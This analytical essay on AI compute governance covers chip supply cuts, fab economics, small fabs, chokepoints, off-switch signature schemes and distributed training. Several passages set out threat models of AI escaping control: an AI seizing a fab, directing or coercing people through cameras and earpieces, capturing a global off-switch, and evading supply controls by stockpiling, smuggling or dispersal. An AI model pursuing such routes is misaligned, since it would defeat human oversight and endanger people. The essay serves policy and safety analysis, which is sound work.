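The best-known analysis came from a study group that NASA convened in 1980. It designed the lunar factory of about 100 tons mentioned earlier, which would dig up moon soil and build copies of itself. To assess closure, the group asked separately whether the factory could make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A factory that fails on any one of these depends on outside supplies. The group expected that it would make sense, at least at first, to bring from Earth some parts that weigh little but are hard to make, such as microelectronics,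 ball bearings and precision instruments. It called these parts "vitamins".

The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath in 2005, is a working example of low closure. It prints many of its own plastic parts, and its owner buys the motors, electronics and metal rods. No government could stop people from building RepRaps by controlling those purchases, because too many firms sell the parts. One missing part is enough to keep a set of machines dependent on outside suppliers, but this creates a chokepoint only if few firms make the part and it has no substitute.

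Where those conditions hold, a supplier can slow growth without cutting anyone off. Suppose that a 100-ton factory can make 95 per cent of a copy's mass and must import the other 5 tons. If the total mass of factories doubles every year for ten years, it reaches 102,400 tons and requires about 5,100 tons of imports. If the supplier sells only 5 tons a year, growth becomes linear, because the factories can add just 100 tons a year, and the total after ten years is 1,100 tons.

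The weakness of this method is that vitamins are small. If each copy needed 5 kilograms of chips, ten doublings would need about 5 tons, which would fit on one lorry. Someone who expected a cut-off could buy the chips in advance, and they would be easy to smuggle. The owners might also accept a worse substitute. An older chip that runs a robot badly is still enough to keep a factory going, so the strength of the chokepoint depends on how much better the best part is than any the owners can make themselves.

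Scattered workshops could escape control without each being self-sufficient, as long as together they made everything they needed or bought it from countries that the overseer cannot influence. A workshop that makes only gearboxes depends on others for almost everything, but if other workshops in the same network make the steel, motors and chips, outsiders have nothing to withhold. Chips are probably the hardest part for an economy of automated workshops to make for itself, because every robot needs them. A government that controlled chip factories would therefore have some hold over the rest of industry as well as over AI.

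### Supply cuts and the units already in use

A supply cut stops new units from arriving but leaves existing units in place, so its effect depends on how quickly they wear out. If a fraction *d* of the units fails each year and nobody replaces them, the number still working after *t* years is *K(t) = K0 × (1 − d)^t*, where *K0* is the number at the start. At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, half of the units still work after about 6.6 years.

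AI processors seem to wear out faster than that. AI Impacts puts their lifespan at about five to seven years. If that is an average, and they fail at a constant rate, 14 to 20 per cent of those still working fail each year, and half are gone after three to four and a half years.

| Loss per year | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years | Time until half are left | Size of a rival that doubles yearly, after 3 years |
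|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 6.6 years | 11 times as large |
| 14% (seven-year life) | 63% | 46% | 4.5 years | 13 times as large |
| 20% (five-year life) | 51% | 33% | 3.1 years | 16 times as large |

Real fleets may shrink more slowly at first. Chips probably fail or are retired more often as they age, rather than at a constant rate, and a fleet that has been growing fast is young. If a developer's fleet doubled every year until the cut-off and every chip lasted exactly six years, nearly 90 per cent of the fleet would still be working after three years, about half after five and none after six. A government that cut off supply would therefore see almost no effect for several years.

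Smuggling extends this further. A fleet that loses 10 per cent of its units a year stays the same size if the owner can obtain replacements for them. That is far easier than supplying the whole fleet in the first place, so a control that lets through only a small share of normal trade can still fail to shrink the fleet.

A cut-off weakens an owner's position relative to others much more. If a rival starts with a fleet of the same size and doubles it every year, its fleet is eight times its original size after three years. Some of the cut-off owner's chips wear out in that time, so the gap is wider than eight to one, as the last column of the table shows. If the owner smuggled in enough chips to replace them, the gap would still be eight to one.

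New rules about chips also spread only as fast as old chips are replaced and new ones are added. A meter or location check built into chips from next year would not affect those already sold. But if the world's fleet doubles every year and loses a tenth of its older chips each year, those sold before the change make up about 9 per cent of the total after three years. Fast growth therefore helps an overseer whose checks come with the new units, provided there are still few enough makers to get the checks installed. It does not make the old chips harmless, and their owners would have a reason to keep them running.

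The usefulness of a supply cut depends on what the overseer fears. If the danger is that one developer will overtake everyone else, keeping its fleet the same size for three years while others grow eightfold removes most of that danger. If the danger is that somebody will train a model above some dangerous level, falling behind rivals doesn't reduce it, and better training methods weaken the effect of the cut. If those methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, a fleet that loses 10 per cent of its chips annually and gets no new ones could do 1.8 times as much useful work each year as the year before, and nearly six times as much after three years.

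## The case that the decisive plants will stay large

A government can control AI through chip sales only while few factories can make the chips. On one view of dispersal, their number will stay small because AI depends on processes that are economic only on a huge scale, even if much of industry moves into small workshops. The advanced chip factory, or fab, is the best test of this view because it is the strongest example. The view would lose that example if somebody learned to make useful AI processors in a building the size of a garage.

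### Why leading-edge fabs are large

A chipmaker builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, usually 300 millimetres across. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, and then remove or add material following the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, a current model costs about $180 million, prints features of 13 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and handles 195 wafers an hour. A newer type that prints 8-nanometre features costs about $380 million, weighs 150 tonnes and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expects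 it to ship 88 of the cheaper type in 2027 and thinks that even TSMC will get fewer than it wants.

Machines this expensive have to process many wafers to be economical. Suppose a fab writes off a $180 million machine over five years, runs it 70 per cent of the time and exposes each wafer 20 times. The machine can then process about 5,000 wafers a month, at roughly $600 each. A small fab making 50 wafers a month would need the same machine and pay $60,000 a wafer for it, before buying anything else.

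The rest of the equipment adds to the problem, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps on machines that work at very different speeds. If an exposure machine handles 195 wafers an hour and an etching machine handles 30, a line with one of each leaves the exposure machine idle 85 per cent of the time. A line with two exposure machines and 13 etching machines would keep them all busy. With dozens of kinds of machine, only a large fab can keep nearly all of them working.

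Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, from July 2026, puts a fab for the newest "2-nanometre" chips at $25 billion to $35 billion, for about 20,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware also notes that an underused fab carries the same fixed depreciation as a full one. If the owner wrote off $30 billion over five years, each wafer would carry about $25,000 of the cost in a full fab and $50,000 in a half-empty one. Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to enter this market, has to fill its plant for the same reason, and its cost model depends on reaching 25,000 wafers.

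Newcomers also need experience, which takes time to gain even with plenty of money. A new process ruins many chips at first, and engineers raise the yield (the share that work) by tracking down the causes of defects one at a time. A common approximation for the yield is *Y = e^(−AD)*, where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For an AI processor of 8 square centimetres, the yield is under 2 per cent at 0.5 defects per square centimetre and about 45 per cent at 0.1. For a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, the yields at the same densities are 61 and 90 per cent, so an inexperienced chipmaker can make small chips at a usable yield long before it can make large ones.

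Engineers learn more slowly when they have fewer wafers to study. A fault that ruins one wafer in a thousand turns up about 20 times a month in a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, but only about once every 20 months in a fab that makes 50. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach mass production, and that there is no shortcut (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan*, 2026). He has also dismissed the idea that large investments can quickly create a rival, saying "It is not money to help you to compete," according to Tom's Hardware.

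Learning is probably the weakest reason to expect fabs to stay large, because the experience doesn't have to come from one building. Four hundred small fabs making 50 wafers a month would produce 20,000 in total. If their machines were identical, engineers could pool the data and apply every fix everywhere, much as makers of solar panels learn from millions of copies of one design. Even Rapidus gives up some output to learn faster, by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. Tom's Hardware describes this as slower and more expensive, but the company expects it to help reduce defects.

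### Attempts to make chips on a smaller scale

Several companies have tried to avoid the cost of EUV machines, though not all of them want small plants.

| Approach | Finest features | Speed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's current EUV machine | 13 nm | 195 wafers an hour | Standard for advanced chips |
| Canon's nanoimprint machine | 14 nm | 80 to 100 wafers an hour | In use for research; no major chipmaker committed to it for processors |
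| Substrate's X-ray machine | 12 nm | No public figure | Laboratory results only |
| Fab2 (formerly Atomic Semi) | About 300 nm, in a founder's garage | Prototypes within hours | Setting up a plant to mass-produce small fabs |
| Minimal Fab | Around 1,000 nm | One half-inch wafer at a time | On sale for prototypes, small runs and training |

Japan's Minimal Fab programme went furthest in shrinking the whole factory. The industry ministry led the project with 140 companies and organisations, and SemiMedia reported in 2020 that a fab started at $5.8 million, against up to $10 billion for one of TSMC's largest. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* describes wafers 12.5 millimetres across and a process that needs no cleanroom. Each wafer has an area of about 123 square millimetres, too small for an 800-square-millimetre AI processor. An EUV machine exposes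 a standard wafer in about 18 seconds, and matching that wafer's area would take 576 of the small ones. The programme aimed to make sensors rather than processors, and by October 2024 the Japanese government was reviving it to train chip workers, according to Shen's *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent*.

Atomic Semi, which renamed itself Fab2 in July 2026, has a more ambitious plan. The chip designer Jim Keller founded it with Sam Zeloof, who made simple chips in his parents' garage as a teenager. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that the company builds every tool itself, down to the pumps and valves, and wants to produce whole fabs in a "fab fab" in Lockhart, Texas. Its lithography uses an electron beam to draw the pattern directly on the resist.

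Electron beams can draw much finer lines than Zeloof managed in the garage, but they are slow. An EUV machine shines light off a patterned mask and prints billions of features at once, while a beam has to draw them one after another. The time needed is the charge the resist requires divided by the beam's current. If the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the beam carries 100 nanoamperes and the pattern covers half the surface, one layer of an 800-square-millimetre processor takes a little over an hour, and one layer of a standard wafer takes about four days. Matching one EUV machine would take about 19,000 such beams. A stronger current would be faster, but electrons repel one another and blur the beam. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography tried using thousands of beams at once, and it went bankrupt in 2018.

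Tom's Hardware concludes that Fab2's method suits only prototypes and small runs. The company has yet to show that it can make fine features in useful numbers, or that fabs from its production line will perform alike. Other makers of compact fabs have the same difficulty. The founder of one, InchFab, told TechRadar that lithography limits both how small features can be and how fast production can run.

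Canon's machine would do most to reduce the cost of a small advanced fab. It stamps the pattern into the resist, costs $15 million to $20 million and uses about 90 per cent less power than an EUV machine. But it lines up successive layers less accurately, with errors of 2.4 to 3.2 nanometres compared with less than 1.1 for EUV, and a single particle caught between stamp and wafer can ruin a chip. It will most likely be used for memory chips, whose patterns repeat.

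Substrate, an American start-up, is often listed with these efforts, but its plants would not be small. It prints with X-rays and needs a particle accelerator or similar source on the scale of a fab. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, judged its sample patterns promising but its claim to halve the cost of leading-edge wafers unproven. Their own model gave a saving of about 25 per cent under favourable assumptions, and they thought volume production could begin at the end of the decade at the earliest. Their firm had worked with Substrate since 2022, though the analysts had no access to its confidential information. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was more sceptical and noted that the company had no product for sale. No production results seem to have appeared since. Substrate also plans to keep the machines in its own fabs, so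 if it succeeded, governments would have one more chokepoint.

The largest investments favour bigger plants. *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up xLight is raising $350 million for a new EUV light source. Patel and colleagues say that one xLight source, housed outside the fab, would supply up to 20 lithography machines, which would make the smallest sensible fab larger than it is now. Elon Musk's Terafab, in Texas, will cost $16.8 billion in its first phase and have 100 million square feet of manufacturing space (ABC News, *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory*, 2026). Musk expects it to be the largest building in the world.

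### What a small fab would have to achieve

A small fab could weaken control over AI even if it charged more than TSMC, provided its processors were good enough for a developer who cannot buy better ones. Such a developer might pay ten times the normal price.

If a standard wafer yields 40 working AI processors, a cluster of 20,000 needs only 500 wafers, which a fab making 50 wafers a month could supply in ten months.

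Chip quality is a much harder problem. If every dimension of a circuit scaled with its smallest feature, a processor with 300-nanometre features would need about 530 times the area of one with 13-nanometre features. A single AI processor would then cover about six standard wafers and use far more power. A useful small fab would therefore have to come much closer to the leading edge than any of the small fabs in the table, and either get a reasonable yield from large chips or link many small ones together.

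SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, has produced "7-nanometre" processors for the phone maker Huawei without EUV machines, which ASML has never sold to China. It used older lithography machines and exposed the finest layers several times. At that generation the method can take 34 patterning steps where EUV needs nine, and it is unclear whether enough of the chips work for large-scale production. The method avoids one chokepoint, but it still needs a large fab full of older machines that ASML also makes.

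AI systems also need very fast memory, which three companies dominate, and factories that can package it together with the processors. Packaging capacity, not wafer output, limited production of AI processors in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's report on Arizona. Anyone running a hidden processor fab would still have to buy the memory and packaging or develop their own.

A small fab would also need machines, resists and blank wafers. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so a fab that bought its lithography machines would depend on a long chain of other firms. Fab2 has decided to build its own tools, which would remove much of that dependence for its customers but make them depend on the plant in Lockhart. Blank wafers are a poor means of control because the owner can store them. Five years' supply for a fab making 50 wafers a month is 3,000 wafers, which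 would fit in a van. Resists usually keep for only about a year, and a few firms, mostly Japanese, make the most advanced ones, so resists might be the better chokepoint, at least for fine features. For coarse chips, both materials are widely available.

Large fabs also give overseers leverage after the machines are delivered, because ASML's engineers keep returning to maintain and upgrade them. This work brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Export controls bar the company from improving the alignment accuracy of machines already in China or raising their speed by more than 1 per cent. A government could hardly impose such a limit on a small fab whose owner makes the spare parts.

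### Skilled workers and scattered machines

Fabs may also be hard to take over because much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, learned on the job and never written down. An AI that seized a fab and lost its staff might be unable to run it. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long this would protect people, as part of their dispute over self-sufficient AI. Cotra expects such AI decades sooner than Lee does.

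Lee suspects that most routine work inside fabs is already automated and that people remain because machines break in ways only specialists understand. He suggests that this expertise may be the hardest thing to move from Taiwan to Arizona. Cotra expects companies to teach it to AI because TSMC cannot expand fast enough to meet demand. She also expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialized methods, but language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from one broad body of training. If robots learn the same way, a fab's unusual tasks may not need separate solutions.

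Lee's doubts come partly from his reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship and wrote that its small pavement delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to the 100 million or more that an economy would need. He also sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives.

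Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker kind of independence. Cotra describes an AI that directs unskilled people through cameras and earpieces, so that it needs their physical labour but not their expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. An AI's need for people's tacit knowledge could therefore stop protecting them well before its need for their physical labour does. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and worries about the point at which a few thousand would be enough, because an AI might coerce or recruit that many. Lee thinks that even the system of cameras and earpieces would need tens of millions, because so much of the work is in particular places, such as mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces.

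Small industrial units would add to that number. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person nearby for the rest. This suits a large plant, where one person can look after many machines. If 1,000 machines in one building each needed an hour of human attention a month, six or seven full-time workers could do the work. If every machine were an hour's drive from the depot and needed a separate trip, it would take about 19 people. If every site needed somebody present around the clock, it would take about 4,200, each working 40 hours a week.

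Until robots can do this work, dispersal would hide plants from overseers, but it would also put workers in thousands of places, and any of those workers could stop work or report what they saw. General-purpose robots could quickly remove the protection these workers provide, since one design would work at every site, and by then there might be no large plants left to watch. A big fab would need few workers even before such robots arrive. Terafab's website gives a planned workforce of 3,000 for the largest facility of its type in the world.

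To detect this change, Lee would track how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how easy they are to repair, because he thinks specialised machines will still need people. Cotra would track how many workers each stage of chip and power production still needs, whatever kind of robot replaces them. Her measure would be more useful to an overseer because it would also show which stages still had enough workers for a walkout to matter.

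### Could AI make small fabs practical?

The case for large fabs rests on processes that human engineers have developed so far. A more capable AI might find others, such as a resist that needs much less charge, a cheap way to run thousands of electron beams, or chips that work despite many defects. Each of these would change a number in the calculations above. A resist that needed a tenth of the charge would let electron beams write ten times as fast, provided the lines stayed sharp enough with fewer electrons.

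Chipmaking may have plenty of room for such improvements, because its engineers avoid change. Patel and colleagues point out that fabs still use yellow lighting to protect their resists decades after it stopped being necessary. Cotra goes much further and imagines superintelligent systems bypassing robots and fabs with tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doubts that anyone can say this is very unlikely. Lee thinks such technology might take decades to develop.

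But AI would improve large fabs as well, and their owners have far more data to train it on. ASML already uses AI to develop new products faster and predict maintenance needs. A small fab would have to improve faster than the large ones to close the cost gap. That gap matters less to a developer who is cut off from normal supply and would accept a more expensive chip if it worked.

Small fabs may have an advantage in research. A wafer typically spends months in a leading-edge fab, so an AI that proposed a new process there would wait a long time for the result. Fab2 aims to turn prototypes around in hours. At that speed, an AI could run hundreds of experiments in the time one takes in a big fab, and use the findings in plants of any size. Small fabs could therefore speed up the development of chip technology and its spread to new countries, even if they never produce many chips.

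A plant costing tens of millions of dollars that made large processors with fine features would be clear evidence against the view that fabs must stay large, provided outsiders measured its yield and output. A second plant that matched those results within a few months, without the first plant's engineers, would be stronger evidence because it would show that the process no longer depended on tacit knowledge. An earlier sign would be large fabs reaching mass production much faster than the one to two years Wei describes. If AI gets much better at process design and new fabs still cost $25 billion or more, physics and the price of machines are more likely to be the limit than engineers' habits.

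## The case that chokepoints are themselves a danger

If advanced chips keep coming from a few large fabs, whoever controls those fabs has power over everyone who needs the chips. Some writers see this as a threat in itself. An overseer can use a chokepoint to stop dangerous activity, but a saboteur, an oppressive government or a hostile AI can also use it to stop harmless activity. On this view, people might be safer if industry dispersed and the chokepoints disappeared.

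### Central plants as targets

Amory and Hunter Lovins made this argument about energy systems in *Brittle Power* (1982), which grew out of a study for the Pentagon's civil defence agency. They warned that the United States could be "turned off by a handful of people", and estimated that a small group could cut off three-quarters of the natural gas supply to the eastern states in one evening without leaving Louisiana. Engineers had created this weakness unintentionally by linking large plants together one at a time without asking how the whole system might fail. The Lovinses found recent attacks on energy facilities in forty countries, but nobody has blacked out most of the United States since, so the book is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they are likely to do.

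They proposed design rules drawn partly from biology and computing. A resilient system consists of small, scattered modules that can stand in for one another and do little harm when they fail. A module that loses its connection keeps working alone, and storage makes failures gradual. During the great blackout of 1965 in the north-eastern United States, the city of Holyoke, Massachusetts, cut itself off from the regional grid and ran on its own gas turbine. The city saved enough in four hours to pay for the turbine.

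Duplicate modules help only if they fail independently. In the Lovinses' example, a computer with eight disk drives might lose one about eight times a year, but if every drive had a twin, both drives of a pair would be down at the same time only about once a century. That gain vanishes if one fault disables every unit, as could happen with software that lets a manufacturer control solar equipment remotely. The modules have to be different from one another as well as small. They also have to be near their users, because a wind farm with hundreds of small turbines is still easy to cut off if one long line carries all its power.

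Each of these rules would also make an overseer's job harder. A module that keeps working after sabotage will also keep working after a lawful order to cut its supplies, and a store that gives a town time for repairs also gives an illicit plant time to outlast an embargo. This hardly mattered for the Lovinses, who wanted to keep homes and hospitals running. Their case is strong for things nobody should ever switch off but weaker for AI. It is hard to apply the rules to one and not the other, because a data centre with its own panels and batteries is as difficult to cut off as a town that has them.

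### Abuse by whoever is in charge

Sastry and colleagues make a careful case for compute governance but also list its dangers. Many people and organisations now control computing, and a regulator with authority over large concentrations of it would hold an increasingly important economic and political resource. Companies might capture the regulator, and governments might use it to suppress dissent. Records of who is computing what would attract thieves. Criminals, or an AI with goals its developers never intended, might take over a remote off-switch and disable computing that people depend on.

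An off-switch becomes a more valuable target as it covers more AI systems. An intruder who took over the system that halts jobs at one AI company could paralyse that company, but one who took over a switch for every AI chip in the world could paralyse far more. A hostile AI might prefer capturing the switch to destroying it, since it could then turn off the AI systems that people were using to defend themselves.

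Decentralised AI would reduce this concentration of power. Kryś and colleagues suggest that cheap models under collective ownership could protect individuals and countries from depending on a few providers. People could also let a model learn from their private data, such as conversations or records from their cars, without handing the data to anyone. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They think governments might not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and society develops adequate defences.

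Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has built a philosophy around such defences. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that don't require giving central authorities more power, such as cleaner indoor air, open-source vaccines and secure software. Buterin distrusts centralised safety because "the center is often itself the source of risk", and notes that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also thinks that if superintelligent AI causes a disaster, the military will probably be responsible, and that governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules. A government-controlled chokepoint might therefore leave the most dangerous projects running.

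Buterin would rely first on legal liability. One of his suggestions is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and does catastrophic harm. Even without inspectors, this would give every owner in an economy of small workshops a reason to secure their machines. However, the owner of a small workshop could not pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would put more pressure on a few large owners than on thousands of small ones.

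He also criticises people who want to spread power without strengthening defence. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control. His case for dispersal therefore depends on what small groups could do with a powerful model. By his own reasoning, dispersal would make people less safe if one group could do more damage than everyone around it could prevent.

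Dispersal could also lead to more intrusive control. Sastry and colleagues propose limiting abuse of controls on computing by exempting ordinary computers, which is possible because data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. But they warn that developers might one day train models on linked gaming processors. A government that still wanted to control training would then have to monitor equipment in people's homes. The moderate option of inspecting a few very large sites and ignoring everybody else exists only while AI computing is concentrated.

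### Who would control new hubs

An economy of small units could develop chokepoints too. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how networks that nobody planned to centralise come to depend on a few hubs. New members tend to join the service that already has the most members, because it is more useful, and rivals then struggle to persuade everyone to switch at once. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange payments, grew from about 500 users in 1977 to some 11,000 by 2016. The internet's designers meant it to route around any broken link, yet roughly 300 cables carry 97 per cent of the traffic between continents.

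Governments can use such hubs to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut them off, which they call the chokepoint effect. A government needs legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using it. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT. The United States could also collect vast amounts of internet data from its own technology companies, but it had no institutions that could make those companies cut other countries off. SWIFT is based near Brussels, but EU financial regulation was so fragmented that the Union could exclude anyone only when all its members agreed.

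The same would probably apply to small factories. If thousands of workshops downloaded their designs from one platform or found customers through one marketplace, the government with authority over the company running it could watch the workshops or shut them out, wherever they were. If they bought steel from hundreds of competing suppliers, no government could do this through their steel supply. Farrell and Newman make this exception for oil, because the world market has too many sellers for any one of them to control access. Dispersal could therefore give some government a great deal of leverage, but which government would depend on which companies succeeded commercially, not on whether it would use that leverage well.

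### Chips and rare earths in late 2026

In the two most important current examples, the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and China restricts exports of rare earths and several metals used in chips. Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things.

| Control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
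|---|---|---|
| US limits on advanced AI chips for China | October 2022 | In force; extended on 19 November 2026 to chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth rules, covering some foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027; ban on sales to the US military remains |

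The American controls seem to have slowed China without stopping it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that they have limited China's access to the best chips. It estimates that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 per cent in China, and that China made 1 to 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States that year. American companies were also spending far more, so the controls explain only part of the gap. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. This spending began before the controls, but Farrell and Newman report that an earlier American move to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips.

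China's controls worked faster. The April 2025 licences covered dysprosium and terbium, which the strongest magnets need, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. The October rules also applied to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long used this kind of control on semiconductors. Farrell and Newman had predicted that states under pressure would try to turn such methods back on their rivals.

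After trade talks, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who describes the similar pause on gallium, germanium and antimony as a sign of goodwill. Controls like these are useful to a government because it can suspend them in return for something else. A limit on dangerous AI would be of little use if a government would lift it for lower tariffs.

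The US government has made similar trades. In November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule that extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms it had blacklisted.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that leverage over rivals can still make AI safer. They think a close race would tempt democracies to cut corners on safety, and a clear lead would give them time to be careful. They add that authoritarian governments tend to hide failures, as the Soviet Union did before the Chernobyl disaster. But a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing one another. Export controls also select buyers by nationality rather than conduct, so a careful laboratory in Shanghai cannot buy the best chips while a careless one in California can. Buterin objects to the controls for this reason, saying they rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side".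 He prefers limits that apply equally to everyone.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest that countries with many data centres could gain power like that of the oil cartel OPEC. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing would be enough, if its owners could credibly threaten to take it offline. But withholding part of a supply mostly raises the price for everyone. A particular developer could still rent computing elsewhere, so a country could use this power to win concessions but probably not to stop a dangerous project.

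### Can two chokepoints check each other?

The United States and its allies control the best chips, while China refines most of the world's rare earths, so each side can do the other serious harm. That might restrain both. Both governments formalised the extension of their truce before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, as Fitzgerald reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), which is some evidence of restraint. But the restraint was limited, since the American rule on rented chips took effect only ten days after Beijing extended its suspension of the rare earth curbs.

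This restraint is also of the wrong kind, because China's threat discourages the United States from tightening chip controls. If the threat worked perfectly, the two chokepoints would cancel out and neither would limit AI development anywhere. To make AI safer, each government would have to threaten to cut off supplies if the other trained a dangerous system, and be able to tell whether it had. Records of magnet and chip sales don't show what a data centre is doing.

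Both threats also get weaker with use, because they encourage the other side to find new suppliers. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips could eventually produce a completely separate supply chain, which would leave outsiders less able to govern AI there than if they had never denied the chips.

### Holding a chokepoint to account

Defenders of chokepoints reply that nobody can stop a dangerous system without a way to cut it off, whatever the advantages of dispersal. Buterin accepts this for emergencies. If liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a security chip that let it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. Each signature would cover every device or none, so no government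 could exempt its own army.

This kind of pause would take effect within a week, whereas a cut in chip supplies takes years. But like meters and location checks, the security chip would be installed only in new hardware, and only if governments could get every important chipmaker to include it. At the growth and wear rates assumed earlier for such checks, about 9 per cent of AI chips would still lack it after three years, so a pause could then just reach the lower end of Buterin's target. Reaching 99 per cent would take nearly six years.

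Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar scheme, modelled on the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon alone. They note that shared control stops people from acting alone but gives enormous power to everyone who holds a veto. How much power each holder has depends on the number of signatures required.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Chance that the intruder can shut the chips down | Chance that the intruder can keep them running during a pause |
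|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |

Buterin's rule requiring all three signatures makes it very hard for an intruder to defeat a pause, but anyone who captures a single signatory can blackmail the whole industry. The rule suits people who fear runaway AI much more than blackmail, and a rule of two out of three would suit those who worry about both. Under any of these rules, having three bodies helps only if they are separate. If they all used the same software, an AI that found one flaw in it could control all three, which is why the Lovinses wanted modules to differ.

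The signatories would also need supervision. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators can demand, public consultation, court review, whistleblower protection, and a reassessment of the rules at least once a year. The chokepoints that governments use today fall well short of these standards. American law exempts export controls from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, and China's commerce ministry can suspend or restore its controls by announcement.

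Buterin thinks even a well-run switch would work only temporarily, because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later. Governments would therefore have to agree on the signatories and equip the chips before anyone built a dangerous system, then use the few years gained to strengthen their defences.

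## Can frontier AI be trained and run on scattered computers?

Buterin expects his off-switch to work only until small computers can do what supercomputers do now. People who think dispersal would end control and those who think the decisive plants will stay large disagree first about how much longer the most capable AI will need large, concentrated computing. The answer differs for a company that links its own large sites (distributed training), for many owners who pool their hardware (decentralised training), and for people who only want to run a finished model.

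### Why chips usually sit close together

Developers train a model on batches of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, after each batch. They usually split each batch among many chips. Each chip calculates a gradient, a list of the changes it would make to every parameter, and all the chips exchange and average their gradients before any of them starts the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. For a model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

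Working in lockstep also makes a large run fragile, because every chip has to wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Even when the system could regroup and continue without the failed chips, it did only 58 per cent of the useful work it could have done.

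DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for longer. Suppose that *M* sites start from the same parameters, *θ*. Site *m* trains on its own data for *H* steps, which changes its parameters to *θm*, and then sends the others the difference, *Δm = θ − θm*. The sites treat the average difference as if it were one large gradient:

*θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + ΔM) / M*

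Here *α* sets how far to move, and DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous movement, which improves the result. If *H* is 500, the sites communicate once every 500 steps, which cuts their traffic 500-fold. Their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training, but the loss of quality in the DiLoCo experiments was small.

Later methods reduce the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Uncompressed numbers take 32 bits each, so the messages shrank by a factor of 146. The sites saved what they left out and added it to later messages. They exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in traffic to a factor of more than 4,000.

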